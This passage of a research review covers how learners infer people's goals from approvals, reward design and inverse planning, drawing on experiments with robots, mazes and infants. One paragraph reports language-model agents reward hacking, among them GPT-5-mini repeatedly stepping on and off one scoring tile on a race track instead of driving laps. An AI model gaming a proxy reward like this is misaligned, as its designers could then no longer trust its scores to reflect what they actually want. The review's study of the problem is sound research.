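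Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe a method closer to the Lavaland planner. It maximises the policy's worst-case return over all rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. This again penalises unfamiliar states, with a weight of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy, which is about 0.5 if r is 0.9 and 2.3 if r is 0.4. In five tasks, including one with a language model, the method achieved better worst-case returns than that of Laidlaw and colleagues and stayed competitive on true reward. But nobody has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

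Both methods treat unfamiliar behaviour as suspect without inferring what the designer meant, even if a better explanation of the proxy would permit that behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) do keep a distribution over rewards learned from preferences, but they use it mainly to counter noisy ratings and biases such as favouring long answers.

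A language model may also guess the purpose of a reward without inverse reward design. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put models on a small race track that gave points for stepping onto arrow tiles, and didn't tell them the goal. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and scored 48.4 on a hidden measure of progress, against 12.7 for GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also collected more of the visible reward, so GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor strategy even by the visible score. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible rewards in the paper's environments, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened.

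### Where the inference can fail

The learner has to know which situations the designer had in mind. If she had watched robots on courses with loops and still kept the bonus, that would be good evidence that she cares about checkpoints, and a learner that thought she had seen only the simple course would wrongly discount it. A learner can also wrongly assume that the designer considered situations she hadn't. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a speaker helping a listener pick mushrooms. When the speaker was thinking only of the current patch but the listener assumed she was also giving advice for later patches, the listener did worse on those later patches than one who took her words literally. A listener that inferred the speaker's planning horizon along with the rewards largely avoided the problem.

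The true reward also has to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. A learner that never considers "only finishing matters" has no reason to avoid looping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees ground only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those values probably couldn't describe what the designer wants, so IRD couldn't find the true reward.

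Mistakes about the designer's options can be just as misleading. If her software lets her reward checkpoints but not progress, the bonus may only show that she had no better way to guide the robot. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this error using demonstrations. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she had to demonstrate one that crossed lava. The learner assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about her reward. In their randomised tests, such errors usually left the robot's behaviour unchanged, but in the worst case a learner can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

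IRD also assumes a roughly competent designer, so it is risky to apply to raw approval. An IRD learner that modelled the dog in the garden-path experiment as a reward maximiser would conclude that most of its trainers wanted it to walk in circles. Designers who write a reward can watch the resulting behaviour and revise it, but these trainers judged only single steps. Changing the agent model partly fixes this. If the learner assumes that the trainers had a short-sighted dog in mind, it can infer that the house is the goal from the feedback of those who praised only correct steps, but not from the feedback of those who praised every path tile.

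Even when all these assumptions hold, a cautious planner can miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that theirs would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Caution can also keep a robot on an old route. Suppose that on another new course, the usual route loses 2 points for time, while a newly built shortcut loses none but skips the checkpoint. Suppose also that there is a third explanation, that only the checkpoint matters and is worth 5 points.

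| | Usual route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| If both matter | 4 | 5 |
| If only finishing matters | 3 | 5 |
| If only the checkpoint matters | 3 | 0 |
| Worst case | 3 | 0 |

With equal starting probabilities, the third explanation gets only about 20%, because a designer who wanted just the checkpoint could as easily have written a reward that made the robot stop there. A robot planning by the average would take the shortcut, which has an expected reward of 4.0, against 3.4 for the usual route. The worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and keeps to the usual route. Taking the worst case at every step is even more cautious. The checkpoint and the finish might each be worthless, so if standing still is worth 0, the robot has no reason to leave the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the posterior to ask the designer further questions will be key to dealing with badly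 specified rewards.

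## Goal inference: explaining an approved step by the plan it serves

A woman walking down the street suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this scene to introduce a way of inferring people's goals from their actions. An observer considers each goal the woman might have, works out how someone with that goal would probably act, and favours the goals that make her actual behaviour likely. A learner can treat approvals in the same way, favouring the goals that would make a person likely to approve a given step.

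Baker and colleagues write the inference with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

The last term is how plausible the goal was before anyone acted. The term before it comes from a model of planning. In the mazes, each step subtracts about 1 from a route's value until the agent reaches its goal, so the agent should take short routes. The model allows for mistakes by having the agent choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value). With β = 1, an action that wastes two steps is about 0.14 times as likely as the best one.

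The environment matters because it determines what else the agent could have done. Suppose two goals lie beyond a wall, and an agent walks round it. If the wall is solid, the route is little evidence of which goal the agent wants. But if the wall has a gap that offers a short cut to one goal, walking round the wall is evidence that the agent wants the other. People who watched animations of these scenes drew the same conclusion.

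In three experiments with 16, 16 and 23 people, the best version of the model had correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 with people's average judgements. In the first experiment, it only slightly outperformed a crude rule that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards, which reached 0.96. The correlations also measure how well the model reproduces people's guesses about goals, which may be wrong.

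### Detours and short cuts

In the third experiment, people watched an agent travel to a marked goal and then predicted its route from a new starting place. Sometimes the agent had gone out of its way to pass through a particular square. Someone who thought it wanted to visit that square would expect another detour. People expected one more strongly when the earlier detours were long, and when paths from several starting places had passed through the same square. The predictions of a model that allowed for a subgoal on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with people's predictions, compared with −0.03 for a model with only a final goal.

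Enough invented subgoals can explain any odd path, so the model gives each extra subgoal a low prior probability. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance, before we observe him, that a man wants to stop at a particular corner on his way home. If he wants to stop there, he always passes it, and if he doesn't, he passes it 2% of the time. The probability that he wants to stop there rises to about 5% after one detour past the corner, 71% after two, and 99% after three.

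A step on the shortest route to a destination needs no further explanation, since the destination accounts for it. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, built this into a warehouse task. Workers had to deliver the items on a list, and could pick up extra items only if that added no steps. Twenty-nine people looked at eight paths for each of 22 jobs and inferred the lists behind them. Their answers had a correlation of 0.973 with a model that used a few lists to explain all eight paths together, but only 0.495 with a model that assumed each worker wanted everything on his path. The second model makes much the same mistake as a learner that treats every approved step as an end.

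Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that learned the lists from past paths. It then watched a new worker set off and fetched one of the items he still needed. After a few examples, it was almost as useful as one that knew the lists from the start.

A detour shows that a person has some reason for the extra step besides reaching the destination, but they may not value the step as an end. A man who stops at the market on his way home probably wants to eat, but an observer who didn't know that markets sell food might conclude that he values visiting the market for its own sake.

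### Planners that run out of keys

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze where some steps are purely means. An agent wants one of three gems, which may be behind locked doors, and each key opens one door. The agent plans a limited distance ahead, carries out that part of the plan and then plans again. The paper's algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each combining a gem with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the algorithm extends the plans and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move.

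In one example, the agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, and then can't open the next door. The algorithm still infers that the agent's goal was the blue gem. Over ten such paths, the algorithm's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people in a pilot study, against 0.51 for a standard method that attributes all mistakes to random actions. When five people steered the agent, the algorithm identified the right gem 79% of the time after seeing three quarters of the path, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

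But the list of possible goals contained only gems. If a person had collected keys for their own sake, like the trained agent in the maze of keys and chests, the algorithm would still have had to infer that the goal was a gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat goals as final and do not model one goal serving another.

### The ladder without the key

To tell means from ends, a learner has to consider both as explanations for an approval. Suppose a person approves when the agent in Montezuma's Revenge climbs the ladder to the key. She may like to see it on the ladder, or she may want it to get the key. If she would approve with a probability of 0.9 in either case, a learner that starts out 50% confident that the ladder is an end will still be 50% confident after a thousand approvals.

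Now take the key away. If the ladder is an end, she still approves with a probability of 0.9, but if it was only a means, the probability drops to 0.1. When she withholds her approval, the probability that the ladder is an end becomes

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The learner has gained more information from one missing thumbs-up than from the thousand it already had. The table gives the same calculation for some variations. All the approval rates are invented.

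| What the learner tries | Approval of the ladder if it is an end | Approval if it is a means | Probability of "end" after approval | Probability of "end" after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the key in place | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Remove the key | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Remove the key, with a 30% chance that she doesn't notice | 0.9 | 0.34 | 73% | 13% |
| Add a rope that is just as quick, and let her choose | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% | 17% |
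| Add a much quicker rope, and let her choose | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

Asking her again doesn't help much if she hasn't noticed that the key is gone. A person who wanted the key and never noticed its absence would be just as likely to approve ten times in a row as a person who likes ladders, so ten approvals raise the probability of "end" only to about 77%. The learner would do better to point out that the key is missing.

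Continued approval can also mean that she values the ladder for something else it leads to. Suppose an enemy patrols the floor below, and the learner gives equal probability to three explanations: she likes the ladder, she wants the key, or she wants the agent out of danger. If she still approves when the key is gone, the second explanation falls to 5% and the other two rise to 47% each. To tell these two apart, the learner has to remove the enemy and ask again.

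### Ways to test an approval

The most direct test is to remove the payoff, which the learner can often do without changing anything real. For example, it can show the person giving feedback a clip of the agent climbing a ladder with nothing at the top.

If the payoff can't be removed, the learner can offer another route to it, as the pill does for Alice's health. The new route should be better than the old one, because someone who only wants the key has no reason to prefer a rope that is just as quick as the ladder. She may choose the ladder half the time, and the learner can infer little from her choice.

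The learner can also check whether she still approves of the step once the goal has been reached. If the agent starts with the key in its hand, climbing for it is pointless. Similarly, a programmer who approves when an assistant runs the tests on her code could judge a clip in which it reruns them after they have all passed. This check assumes that the step has no further use, but a second run might catch an intermittent fault, and a second key might open another door.

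In all these cases, she may have stopped approving for an unrelated reason. The dog trainers' praise faded as the dog improved, for example, and people change their minds about what they want. Restoring the original set-up is a simple check. If she approves again once the key is back, the key was probably the reason.

Asking her why is easier than any of this, and she may name an end that the learner hadn't considered, such as keeping away from the enemy. But people don't report their own values consistently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that even the order of the questions can change the answers. So the learner should treat her answer as another explanation to test, preferably by removing whatever she named.

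### Infants and a lamp

In a well-known 2002 experiment, 14-month-old infants seemed to reason about a method an adult didn't use. The adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her holding a blanket round herself because she was cold. The infants got the lamp a week later. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 69% of those who had seen her hands free touched it with their heads, but only 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket did.

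The researchers reasoned that an adult with free hands could have used them, so her choice of the forehead must have had some advantage. An adult clutching a blanket couldn't use her hands, so the infants, whose own hands were free, could ignore the odd method. On this account, infants copy a means only when the situation doesn't explain why the adult used it.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants from the head movement. They found the original difference again, with 10 of 14 infants copying the free-handed adult and 4 of 14 copying the one in the blanket. But when the adult had already worn the blanket through a five-minute warm-up, 11 of 15 infants copied her, although her hands were just as occupied. That is hard to explain if infants were reasoning about her constraints.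 The researchers also put red smiley faces on the table to distract infants from a free-handed adult. Eight of 15 copied her, a rate that didn't differ significantly from either of the first two groups.

Another theory is that infants copy movements that match their own. They put their hands on the table when they lean forward, as the free-handed adult did. But this theory doesn't explain why infants copied the adult once they were used to her blanket, because her hands were still underneath it.

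Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. The adult in these studies didn't pretend to be cold, so children may not have realised that she couldn't use her hands. Because each group had so few children and the experiments differed in so many small ways, it remains unclear whether infants this young infer why someone chose a method. The design is still worth borrowing for a learner, since it varies whether the person had an alternative.

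Older children often copy steps that plainly do nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) describes three- and four-year-olds copying useless actions on a transparent puzzle box, whereas chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip them and go straight for the reward. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found that such copying increased with age among 94 children aged five to eight, and *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) reports the same behavior in adults who didn't know they were in an experiment.

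People may copy a deliberate step that seems useless because they assume it must be necessary, or because they want to be like the person they are copying. Both reasons can be sensible. Clinking glasses isn't necessary for drinking, for example, so a learner that dropped every step with no visible function would stop doing it. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025) argues that children choose between copying a method and copying only its result, depending on whether they think they are learning a practical skill or a social convention. A learner needs a similar distinction, because an approved step that achieves nothing may be a mistake or a custom that people value for itself.

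### Odd goals or bad planning

The agent that used its key on the first door may have wanted the blue gem and planned badly, or wanted to open that door and planned perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes her biases. Even if a learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation, many different pairs of reward function and planner fit that behaviour. She might want nothing and act from fixed habit, or look only one step ahead and want each action for its own sake. She might even want the opposite of what she appears to want and always choose the worst way to get it.

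The second description treats every means as an end, and the ladder tests can't rule it out. If she withholds approval when the key is gone, then under this description she likes climbing in rooms with keys and dislikes it in rooms without them.

It would be natural to reject such a description as contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. A short program can generate each of the strange descriptions from the behaviour itself. A realistic description has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. (They prove the first point under mild assumptions about the programming language, and offer the second as a conjecture.)

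A learner therefore needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. Inverse planning assumes that people are roughly rational, and the ladder calculation assumes particular approval rates. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. The experiments by Baker and colleagues are also useful here, because a model that reproduces people's judgements may have captured some of the assumptions behind them.

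### People who are teaching or still finding out

A person who knows that a learner is watching may act differently. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some people to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the goals, people who were showing a partner took a route that ruled out the other possible goals on an average of about 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with about 1.1 for people who were only asked to reach the goal.

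In a second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe, worth 0 points, and others cost 2 points. People who were teaching took roundabout routes over the safe colours and even looped between them. Inverse planning would normally take such a detour as a sign that the person wanted to visit those tiles, though she only meant that they did no harm. The remedy is to model the teacher as choosing a path according to what an observer would conclude from it. Ho and colleagues write this as

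P(path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

where a larger α means a more careful teacher. Misreading the detours did less damage than one might fear. A standard algorithm that assumed people were simply doing the task still learned the rewards better from those who were teaching. But praise that someone gives to encourage or direct a learner, like the rewards for an empty bowl in Sophie's Kitchen, may not be so forgiving.

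People may also not yet know what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries different kinds of film until she discovers that she likes thrillers. They assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. A system that recommends whatever she chose last will then do nearly as well as she does. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes other kinds of film, because once she has settled on thrillers she gives little further evidence about comedies. The system has learned what to recommend without learning why she likes it, so it may have nothing useful to suggest when no thrillers are left.

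Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result when they assume that her choices are noisy in a known way, with small mistakes more common than large ones, and that her estimates become accurate over time. In tasks with several steps, however, the system recovers the value of each action rather than its reward, so it would still have to separate the ladder from the key.

### Guesses by language models

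Inverse planning needs a list of possible goals, and outside a maze nobody can write a complete one. A language model could suggest candidates, since it was trained on many accounts of why people do things. Results from 2026 on how well models guess are mixed. The simulated user in the TellOnce test missed about a third of researchers' preferences, and only some models guessed that they should drive laps on Çağatan and Zhao's race track. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

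Neither test varied the payoff, so a model could do well by recognising a familiar kind of task. A harder test would show the model a person's approvals of climbing the ladder while the key was there, then have it predict her response to the same climb with the key gone. The model should also output a confidence level, because a learner given a confident but wrong prediction would have no reason to ask her.
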